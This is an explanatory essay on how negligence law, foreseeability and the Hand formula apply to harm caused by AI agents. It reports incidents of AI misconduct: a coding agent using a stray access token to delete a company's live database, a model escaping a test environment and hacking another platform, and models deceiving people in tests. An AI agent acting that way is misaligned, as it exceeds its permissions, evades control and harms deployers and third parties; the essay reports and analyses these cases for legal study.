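# Foreseeability and Reasonable Care in Liability for Harm Caused by AI Agents

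## Negligence law and the people behind an AI agent

Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. It is the most general part of tort law, which lets an injured person (the plaintiff) sue the party responsible (the defendant) for compensation. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to pursue a task, with little or no human approval of each one. When an agent does damage, a court hearing a negligence claim must decide what the people and companies behind it could reasonably have foreseen and whether they took enough care.

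In late April 2026, PocketOS, a small firm that sells software to car rental companies, had the coding agent Cursor at work in a test environment. Cursor was running a model from Anthropic. After running into a credential problem, the agent found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the company's live database, and the backups were stored nearby (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

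Four companies could be sued. Anthropic trained the model, the company behind Cursor built the coding agent on top of it, PocketOS put the agent to work, and the cloud provider's system accepted the token. PocketOS might want to sue any of the other three, and a rental firm that could not open its bookings the next morning might want to sue all four. On Brinsa's account, the agent tried to fix the credential problem on its own, so none of the four can point to a person who ordered the deletion.

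### Agents, developers, deployers and users

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts language models, which produce content on request, with agents, which act towards a goal. An agent makes a plan and carries it out with outside tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. That instruction leaves the method almost entirely open, including when the agent should ask for consent and whether it may delegate to other agents. If the agent causes harm, the user may never have considered the act that caused it.

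The developer is the organisation that trains or builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its task, tools and permissions. The user gives it a particular instruction. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic and the maker of Cursor were the developers, PocketOS was the deployer, and the user was whoever gave the agent its task that day. A company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI was both in July 2026, when one of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the incident as a case of harm from a developer's internal use of its own model.

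In the common law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot agree to anything in that sense, and nobody can sue it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on AI harms also assumes that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. A California statute bars defendants from pleading the AI's autonomy as a defence. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, likewise refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, Brinsa reports.

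A defendant who loses that excuse is liable only if the plaintiff can also show fault in something a person or company did. In the PocketOS case, that might be leaving a working token where the agent could find it, or building an agent that could delete a volume without anyone's approval.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has five elements, and the plaintiff must establish every one.

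| Element | Question | Who decides in a US court | Does foreseeability matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the defendant owe reasonable care to people in the plaintiff's position? | Judge | Yes |
| Breach | Did the defendant take less care than a reasonable person would have taken? | Jury | Yes |
| Factual cause | Would the injury have happened even if the defendant had taken care? | Jury | No |
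| Proximate cause | Was the harm closely enough related to the risk that made the conduct careless? | Usually the jury | Yes |
| Injury | Did the plaintiff suffer a kind of harm that negligence law covers? | Judge on the kind of harm, jury on the facts and the amount | No |

A US judge can also decide a question instead of the jury when the evidence allows only one reasonable answer. In England, a judge sitting alone decides all five questions in almost every case.

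Ramakrishnan imagines a case in which an agent running a household's appliances malfunctions and the house burns down. Duty is easier to establish here than breach. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to the people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Those people include the homeowner and probably the neighbours. To assess breach under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, which depends on how likely and how serious a fire looked beforehand.

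The homeowner must also prove factual cause. If the developer was at fault for skipping a safety test, the homeowner must show that the test would have prevented the harm, for example by exposing the problem and leading the developer to fix the agent or hold it back. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed the burden of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. Juries also tend to decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation.

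The reply is a good one under existing doctrine, but it relies on leniency that no plaintiff can count on. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, told Consumer Finance Monitor in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) that he expects causation to be among the hardest and most contentious issues in AI cases. He observed that the duty of care is empty if nobody can ever prove causation.

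Foreseeability also matters to proximate cause. Most courts now hold that a third party's misuse, such as a burglar tricking the same household agent into unlocking the door, cuts off the defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Lawyers disagree about how specifically the defendant must have foreseen the harm. Van der Merwe and his co-authors concede that the concept is pliable and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

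### Other kinds of liability

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused no matter how careful it was. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. When judges decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how far reasonable care could reduce its risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, though courts seldom add new activities and usually decline to hold a maker strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. Some scholars favor strict liability for AI on policy grounds. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

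Products liability, the set of rules on harm from defective products, is only partly strict. The maker's care is irrelevant when an item departs from its intended design, as when a bottle explodes because of a hairline crack. For a dangerous design, most courts weigh risks against benefits, and for a missing warning they ask what was reasonable. Both inquiries are therefore close to negligence, as Sharkey (2024) shows in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. But Geistfeld explained that jurors examine the product itself in a products case and the defendant's conduct in a negligence case. This difference can matter a good deal for AI, because an automated search, rather than the developer, finds a model's internal numbers. Ramakrishnan points out that asking jurors about "an alternative design" is therefore an awkward way to address a complaint that the developer tested too little.

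An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised impeccably. This liability depends on the employee's care, so it does not arise if the employee committed no tort. Several scholars would treat an AI agent like the employee. Ramakrishnan objects that this makes liability depend on the wrong facts. If a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat and it made the answer up, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied, the model arguably behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape liability even though the developer's own carelessness caused the harm. The rule also covers only acts within the job, and an agent sent to buy party supplies that defrauds an unconnected stranger has probably acted outside it. Geistfeld is more willing to judge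 agents as one judges people. He suggested that where agents deal with humans online, courts could plausibly expect them to behave as a reasonable person would, and would then not need to examine how the model works.

### Why negligence is the likeliest route

Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Products liability may also apply, but no state high court has settled whether software is a product, and lower courts are divided. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product. A California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but let the negligence claims against them continue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major tort suit over a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, a federal trial court in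 Florida classed the chatbot as a product. The parties have since agreed to settle. In the European Union, a 2024 directive counts software as a product.

Sharkey argues that US courts should drop the old test of whether a thing is tangible and classify AI as a product because it can cause harm on a large scale. Geistfeld sees a difficulty because AI models output only information, and courts have tended to treat the content of information as a service. He expects plaintiffs with physical injuries to plead both negligence and products liability and let the court choose.

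Even a clear ruling that AI is a product would not displace negligence, because products liability covers only harm from products that someone has sold or distributed. If a developer guards a dangerous model badly and an insider steals it and uses it to kill people, a negligence claim can succeed even though nothing was sold. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court held that whoever possesses anthrax must take care against its theft and criminal misuse. A developer also owes reasonable care if it keeps a model off the market but uses it to sell subscriptions on message boards, where the model confirms a reader's delusions about his brother and the reader attacks the brother. Many cases involving agents would concern models that have not been sold or distributed, because developers run powerful agents internally before anyone else can buy them.

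The outcome of a lawsuit is still unpredictable. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September 2026, OpenAI was facing a suit over attacks by its agents, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House nonetheless prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. Experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue, and Congress is drafting bills.

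### Financial and emotional loss

The general duty of care covers physical injury and property damage, but usually not purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on a careless audit of a company, and New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence. That is still the rule unless the plaintiff has a contract or some other special relationship with the defendant. A plaintiff can recover financial loss that follows from damage to their own property.

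This rule would be an obstacle for a car rental firm that lost a day's business because PocketOS's data was deleted. The firm would probably do better with a contract claim against PocketOS. PocketOS would have a stronger claim if a court treated the deleted data as damaged property, but it is far from certain that a court would.

Similar limits apply to emotional harm. A plaintiff can rarely recover for distress unless they saw a close relative killed, were in physical danger themselves, or were in one of a few special relationships. Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole". If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot traumatises a child through sexualised conversation, the developer has breached no duty that courts now recognise, although most people would expect it to pay.

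He proposes a new and deliberately narrow duty. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime, such as fraud, if a human did it. He argues that a general duty to avoid causing distress would reach too far, because it could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot its users had grown attached to. A general duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to liability when a pupil turns to crime. Unlike the teacher, the developer made the wrongdoer, and many developers have promised governments to guard against this kind of behaviour.

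The closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The case only partly supports the proposal, because the court stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this particular employee was a risk. A developer could argue that it had no such warning about its model. Ramakrishnan answers that researchers have already observed frontier models deceiving people in tests. No court has yet adopted the proposed duty, and until one does, people who lose only money to an agent will often have no negligence claim against its developer.

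### The American Law Institute's project

Judges may eventually get guidance from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose statements of tort law US courts often follow. *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced that the Institute's Council had approved a project on civil liability for AI. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are its reporters, the scholars who draft the text. There are too few decided cases to summarise in one of the Institute's Restatements, so they are writing Principles, which work out how existing doctrine would apply to AI. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage for now, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, so it does not address financial or emotional loss.

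The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is at an early stage. According to a meeting notice, a Preliminary Draft was to go before advisers and interested members on 30 October 2026. The Council and the membership must then approve each part. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that the whole project will easily take a decade, but that it could have influence much sooner because courts cite the Institute's preliminary drafts.

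## How precisely a harm must be foreseeable

Whether a harm was foreseeable usually depends on how it is described. Before PocketOS lost its database, most software engineers would have agreed that a coding agent might delete something important, but few would have predicted the exact route from a credential problem to a stray token to the loss of the live data. Since both descriptions fit the incident, a plaintiff's lawyer will prefer the general one and a defence lawyer the detailed one.

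Critics have objected for more than a century that a judge or juror can call virtually any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable, as *Foreseeability Conventions* recounts. The idea behind the test is still hard to reject. Owen (2009) quotes Baron Pollock, an English judge, who wrote in 1850 that no defendant should be liable for consequences that no reasonable man would expect. Courts have also somewhat limited lawyers' freedom to choose how much detail to use in describing a harm, because the amount that matters differs between duty, breach and proximate cause.

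### Duty and the foreseeable victim

In August 1924, Helen Palsgraf was waiting for a train to Rockaway Beach when a man with a package jumped aboard a different train that was already moving. One railway guard pulled him in, another pushed him from behind, and the package fell on the rails. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper, and contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales further along the platform, and they hit Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (1928), New York's highest court overturned the award by four votes to three.

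Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the guards had not wronged Palsgraf, even if they had wronged the owner of the package. They could not have known from the package that dropping it might hurt someone many feet away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. On this view, a person owes a duty only to those whom a reasonable observer would have seen to be in danger.

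Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to threaten others' safety unreasonably. Someone who drives recklessly down Broadway is negligent whether they hit another car or miss it by an inch. He would let anyone injured by a careless act sue, even someone outside the area of apparent danger, with proximate cause as the only limit. Andrews admitted that judges set this limit for practical reasons rather than by logic.

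Andrews would have let the jury's verdict stand. He reasoned that, given such an explosion, injury to someone on the platform was very probable, even if nobody could have predicted what form it would take. He and Cardozo disagreed largely because Andrews began his analysis with the explosion, while Cardozo began with a parcel wrapped in newspaper.

Cardozo's opinion is of limited use to AI developers. He required a foreseeable victim, but an agent's victims are often easy to foresee. He also said that a defendant need not have had notice of the "particular method" by which an accident would happen, so long as the possibility of an accident was clear. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital that relies on an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. The patient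 is a foreseeable victim because scheduling errors endanger the patients on the list. A stranger would have a harder case if the same agent somehow got into another company's systems and caused an injury there.

Foreseeability can also widen a duty. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Cardozo held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to people it had no contract with, because a badly made car would foreseeably injure whoever drove it. Like those people, the patient who died in Abungu's example had never agreed to the developer's terms.

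### Breach and the range of dangers

Jurors assessing breach consider all the dangers the conduct created. Cardi, in *Purging Foreseeability*, gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, while the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They will owe very different sums, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same dangers.

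The jury therefore judges whether the developer of the hospital agent was careless as of the day it released the agent. If the developer never tested whether the agent could misjudge an urgent case, the jury can consider every patient whom such a mistake might have harmed. The jury weighs how likely and how serious those harms looked at the time against the precautions available.

The jury must go by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. Defendants will need this protection in cases about agents, because an agent's log can show every step that led to an injury, and a chain of errors tends to look inevitable to someone who already knows the outcome.

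### Proximate cause and the kind of harm

At the proximate cause stage, courts look more closely at the plaintiff's own injury. In *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983), Connecticut's supreme court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". According to Abungu, a claim can fail at this stage because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too unexpected, or the plaintiff was outside the zone of danger.

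American courts have found harm foreseeable even after some very odd chains of events. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent an engine around a circular track until it struck the same train again, and the court held that a passenger's injury in the second crash was foreseeable. In a New York case from 1938, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that this was foreseeable too. Arguing only that an AI agent failed in a strange way may therefore do little to help its developer.

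English law has a more settled rule, which requires the kind of damage to be foreseeable. The rule comes from *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961), a case named after a ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a dock where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the dock. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, although anyone could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, therefore held that the operators were not liable for the fire. It rejected the older rule in the *Polemis* case, on which Andrews had relied in *Palsgraf*, that a careless person must pay for all the direct results.

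In 1966, the owners of other ships damaged in the same fire won before the same court, which had found the fire unforeseeable in 1961. The owners had produced different evidence, and the judges concluded that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords decided how precisely the "kind" of damage must be foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell in, and an explosion burned one of them badly. The judges held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that it did not matter that an unexpected explosion had caused them.

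A year later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker knocked a lid into a vat of very hot liquid. Moisture in the lid turned to steam, and the resulting eruption burned a man standing nearby. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The two decisions are hard to reconcile under one principle. Both outcomes would have been reversed if the *Hughes* judges had asked whether an explosion was foreseeable and the *Doughty* judges had asked only whether burns were.

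When someone is physically injured, English judges now tend to choose the broader description, as Abungu observes. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), two teenagers jacked up a rotting boat that a council had left on its land, and it fell on one of them. The House of Lords described the risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, so the council was liable. An English judge would probably treat the hospital case the same way, because death from delayed surgery is an ordinary result of bad scheduling, even if the agent made the mistake in an unusual way. The developer would have to persuade the judge that the agent's behaviour was more like the eruption in *Doughty*.

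### How US states differ on duty

In the United States, how precisely a harm must be foreseeable matters most at the duty stage, because a judge can end the case there before a jury hears it. Cardi argues that foreseeability has become judges' main tool for rejecting claims they consider unworthy. He thinks the concept is so indeterminate that judges treat similar cases differently.

The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts removes foreseeability from the duty question and considers it under breach and proximate cause. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have done the same, and courts in New Mexico and Kentucky followed later. Oregon's supreme court also prefers to leave foreseeability to juries, except in extreme cases, which judges decide. According to *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023), the court reasons that a finding of negligence expresses the community's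 values, and that judges are no better placed than jurors to express them.

Most states have kept foreseeability as part of the duty analysis, but they disagree on what must be foreseeable. In a survey of every US jurisdiction published in 2011, Cardi found that courts were divided almost equally among four formulas. Some courts ask about the harm in question, some about harm to the plaintiff, some about the risk, and some only about foreseeability in general.

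The survey also found that judges differ in how closely they look at the facts, and these differences are more important. Most examine the particular plaintiff's injury. Others ask whether the conduct created a class of risk that includes the injury, which sounds more general but often leads them back to the particular facts. Only a few consistently ask whether the conduct created some general range of harm and leave the plaintiff's own injury for proximate cause. Abungu, who summarises these findings, thinks little has changed since.

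Some evidence suggests that the choice between judge and jury affects how many people die. Edwards (2024), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test*, used differences in state precedent to test whether foreseeability rules affect accidental deaths, infant mortality and the number of tort cases filed. It made little difference whether courts considered foreseeability under duty or under proximate cause. But accidental deaths and infant mortality rose in states where judges decide the question. One possible explanation is that companies and doctors take less care when a judge is more likely to dismiss the claim. Infant mortality has many causes, though, and the rule about who decides foreseeability is a remote one, so this finding needs confirmation before anyone bases a liability rule for AI on it.

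### The argument that agents are too unpredictable

Agents raise a difficulty that was absent in *Palsgraf*, because their developers do not specify everything an agent will do. A conventional program is like a vending machine, where the programmer has fixed what happens when someone presses a button. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts this with a spam filter that works out its own rules from examples of spam and ordinary email. Large neural networks take this much further, to the point that their developers often cannot explain a given output. An agent built on such a network also chooses its own steps.

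Several scholars, whose reasoning Abungu sets out, think the unpredictability of AI systems defeats the foreseeability test. Yavar Bathaee points out that AI models find patterns and solutions that no human would think of. He asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. Mark Chinen argues that as a system learns and adapts on its own, the link between any human decision and the eventual harm breaks. Development is also spread across so many people that it may be impossible to say whose fault the harm was.

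Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland focus more on proof. A plaintiff who cannot reconstruct how the system reached its decision cannot find the root cause of the failure, and so may be unable to show fault. A developer cannot know which tests or safeguards would be enough. Even where somebody clearly made a mistake, the AI's unforeseeable act may break the causal link between that mistake and the injury.

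Bathaee's question relies on the long description of the harm. The developer of the hospital agent cannot predict which patient the agent will rank wrongly, or why, but it can predict that an agent ranking thousands of patients will sometimes make such a mistake, and that some of the patients affected will be very ill. That could be enough for foreseeability under *Hughes*, and even under Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf*. Benhamou and Ferland's point about proof is harder to answer, because the patient's family must still identify something the developer did carelessly, however broadly a judge describes the harm.

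Herbosch attributes much of this pessimism to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted refinements. Courts already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice cases, for example, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient. On foreseeability, he would allow liability if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

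Gabriel Weil takes a similar view of proximate cause. He would hold a developer liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific injury.

### Abungu's proposal

Abungu agrees with both of them but thinks they explain only how courts could cope with unpredictability, not why the law should respond to it by helping plaintiffs. He argues that the law should do so because developers chose that unpredictability.

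Abstraction is the engineering practice of specifying a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how they relate. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and his co-authors give the example of a coffee machine, which takes in water and beans and produces coffee. The engineer does not consider where the beans come from. When engineers draw such a boundary, they also decide which problems to leave to others.

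Abungu argues that AI developers do this when they set a mathematical goal and let training find whatever rules achieve it. They adopt transformers, the network design behind most current language models, because these are more accurate than simpler models that people can interpret. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they define a reward and let the model find its own way of earning it. These decisions make the models opaque and autonomous, and he thinks it would be unfair to let developers use that opacity and autonomy as an excuse.

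US courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct made the facts hard to establish. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's supreme court required the hotel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. Abungu proposes applying the same reasoning to AI. The analogy is imperfect because the hotel had broken a safety statute that required a lifeguard or a warning sign, whereas no law forbids training a neural network.

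His proposal concerns personal injury claims against the developers of AI agents. When deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care, judges would treat any personal injury from the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (its pursuit of something its developers did not intend) as foreseeable. The plaintiff would not need to trace the injury to a particular design choice. The rules on breach and proximate cause would not change, and the jury could still examine the details when applying them.

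The effect on the hospital case depends on the state.

| How judges approach duty | Example | The hospital case now | The hospital case under Abungu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| They presume it in practically every case | Oregon | The family's claim goes ahead | No change |
| They presume it unless policy reasons defeat it | Iowa, Nebraska | The developer can argue that AI's value to healthcare outweighs open-ended liability, and might win | Only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, defeat the duty, so the claim goes ahead |
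| They examine the facts of each case | New York | The family must show that this scheduling error was foreseeable, and may lose before trial | An injury from misuse, misalignment or malfunction is enough, so the claim goes ahead |

In New York, the developer would argue that the mistake arose from how the agent's planning interacted with this hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it. Abungu thinks that argument could succeed before trial. A judge who accepted it would be reading *Palsgraf* very generously to the developer, since Cardozo did not require a defendant to foresee the particular way the harm would happen.

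Cardi's survey also found that a majority of courts prefer to leave foreseeability to the jury even when they treat it as part of duty. The obstacle may therefore be smaller than Abungu suggests, but it is real. Kentucky changed its approach partly because judges were ending too many cases early in defendants' favour.

Under the proposal, the developer can still repeat its argument at the proximate cause stage, where an unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim, sometimes without the jury deciding the point. Abungu considers the existing rules on proximate cause fair to both sides. Families like the cardiac patient's would be better protected if courts also adopted Weil's broad view of proximate cause.

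### Could developers have chosen otherwise?

Abungu lists several alternatives to transformers that are more transparent, including decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks. He concedes that developers often reject them because they are less accurate or harder to scale. Nobody knows how to build a general coding agent like Cursor out of a decision tree, so the choice is often between an opaque agent and no agent. He also acknowledges that researchers are far from explaining how large networks work, so it is hard to argue that developers could remove most of the opacity if they made transparency a priority.

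He answers some related objections more successfully. Developers do spend money on making models interpretable, but he regards this as an attempt to repair a problem after putting performance first. The whole industry does use the same methods, but courts have long held that an industry's custom can be careless. New York's highest court did so in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), where a landlord had not replaced an old glass shower door with safety glass.

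The argument from choice works better for some tasks than others. A hospital could buy a scheduler that follows written rules and never moves a critical patient without a doctor's agreement. If such a system performs nearly as well as an opaque one, choosing the opaque one needs justification. Where no transparent system can do the job, opacity alone is poor evidence of carelessness. But a company that knowingly sells something it cannot fully predict has at least foreseen that it will sometimes be surprised, so it cannot use its surprise as a complete defence. Abungu's rule about duty requires no more than that.

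### Can people guard against what they cannot anticipate?

The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to entirely removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that an obligation to prevent injuries nobody could foresee is unreasonably burdensome. It is also unlikely to make anyone more careful, since people cannot take precautions against something they do not expect.

Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter for breach and proximate cause, and that a lower threshold for duty has other benefits, such as giving injured people access to the courts. He adds that it might encourage general precautions, including more transparent models. Esper and Keating's view partly supports his. They criticise judges who decide duty on minute factual details, arguing that rules about duty should be general enough to guide future conduct.

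The point about general precautions deserves more weight than Abungu gives it. Human approval for deletions could have been required without predicting why an agent might delete PocketOS's database. Likewise, requiring a doctor's consent before a critical patient is moved down a surgical list would work against a software bug, a hacker or a misaligned agent. Esper and Keating's objection is strongest when a precaution could have covered the harm only if someone had imagined that harm first.

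Abungu also considers the worry that more liability will discourage useful innovation. He answers that his proposal covers only a small share of AI applications and that careful developers could still defend themselves at trial. Going to trial is expensive even for a defendant who wins, so his answer does not fully resolve the worry.

### Deployers and companies in between

The hospital did not choose a transformer or decide how to train it, so an argument based on developers' design choices cannot justify a special rule against deployers, and Abungu does not propose one. But the hospital let an agent rank its patients and decided how much authority the agent would have. It owes those patients a duty of care under ordinary principles, so the dispute would be about whether relying on the agent was reasonable. Herbosch covers this situation more easily because his test of the foreseeable category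 applies to both developers and deployers.

Companies that build agents on somebody else's model fall between the two. The maker of Cursor chose much of its agent's autonomy, because it decided how the agent would use tools and when it would ask for approval. But it had little part in the agent's opacity, because it did not train the underlying model. Abungu would let jurors consider whether fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) had changed a model so much that its original developer should not be liable. He does not explain how judges should divide the duty between two companies that each made some of the relevant choices.

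### How the court in *Garcia* treated duty

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), federal judge Anne Conway described the risk broadly. Megan Garcia's teenage son had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On the question of duty, the order held that by releasing the app to the public, the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

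Conway did not require Garcia to show that anyone could have predicted these conversations or this death. Her approach is close to what Abungu recommends, though it rests more on Florida law than on any theory about AI. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's supreme court held that duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a general zone of risk, and that whether the specific injury was foreseeable is a question of proximate cause. A judge in a state where duty depends on the facts of each case might have required Garcia to show more.

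The order is weak authority for other reasons too. Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Law360 noted that these included many claims that the defendants already knew about the dangers. A developer without such knowledge could try to distinguish the case. And because the parties agreed to settle, no jury decided whether the death was in fact foreseeable.

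### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading its autonomy as a defense when a plaintiff alleges that the AI caused harm. Unlike Abungu's proposal, the statute covers deployers and users as well as developers, and it is not limited to personal injury.

The statute expressly allows defendants to raise other defences and to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so it does not make anyone automatically liable. If the hospital case arose in California, the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent, not the company, moved the patient down the list, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected this kind of failure.

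The argument that an error was unforeseeable can be hard to tell apart from the defence that AB 316 forbids, because a developer would support either one by pointing to the agent's ability to choose its own steps. Judges will have to decide how much evidence of that ability jurors may hear and what they may use it for. They will also have to decide how precisely the harm must have been foreseeable, because AB 316 does not specify this.

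## How the care required rises with the foreseeable risk

The care a company owes rises with how likely and how serious a harm looked beforehand, so reasonable care does not require unlimited spending to prevent a harm that is foreseeable but very unlikely. Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the company, depend on how knowingly it ran the risk. Compensation does not depend on how the risk looked beforehand or how knowingly the company ran it. A company found liable for a $5 million fire it could only just have foreseen owes the same $5 million as one that expected the fire, although a court may divide the sum by percentage among several careless parties.

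### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after workers adjusted their ropes badly. The wind and tide carried them into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in one barge, the *Anna C*. She sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

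In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit considered whether a barge's owner was partly to blame after the barge broke away. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the expected harm (B < P × L). A storm or a crowded harbour makes a breakaway more likely and so increases the care required. The burden includes limits on the bargee's freedom as well as expense, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

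Hand put no numbers into his formula. He held only that in a wartime harbour, where hurried crews moved barges all day, the company should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight. The company therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It still recovered in full for the collision damage, because the bargee's presence would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose.

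*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether the formula defines negligence. California's standard jury instruction does not mention it. But the same three considerations appear in ordinary descriptions of reasonable care, including Kevin Frazier's account of AI lawsuits in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to order chemicals for its warehouse. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will order something that reacts with the existing stock and starts a fire, causing $5 million of damage to the neighbours' buildings. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. The company could pay a chemist to approve the agent's orders, and could also hire an outside firm to audit the agent.

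| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a fire | Expected harm prevented if a fire costs $5 million | Expected harm prevented if a fire costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | $40,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $75,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Audit, in addition to the approval step | $60,000 | Falls from 0.5% to 0.3% | $10,000 | $200,000 |

If a fire would cost $5 million, the company is careless to omit the approval step, which costs $40,000 and prevents $75,000 of expected harm. It may reasonably skip the audit, which costs $60,000 and prevents only another $10,000. If the neighbour is a chip factory and a fire would cost $100 million, the audit prevents another $200,000 and reasonable care requires it. The audit is worth its price once the possible loss exceeds $30 million.

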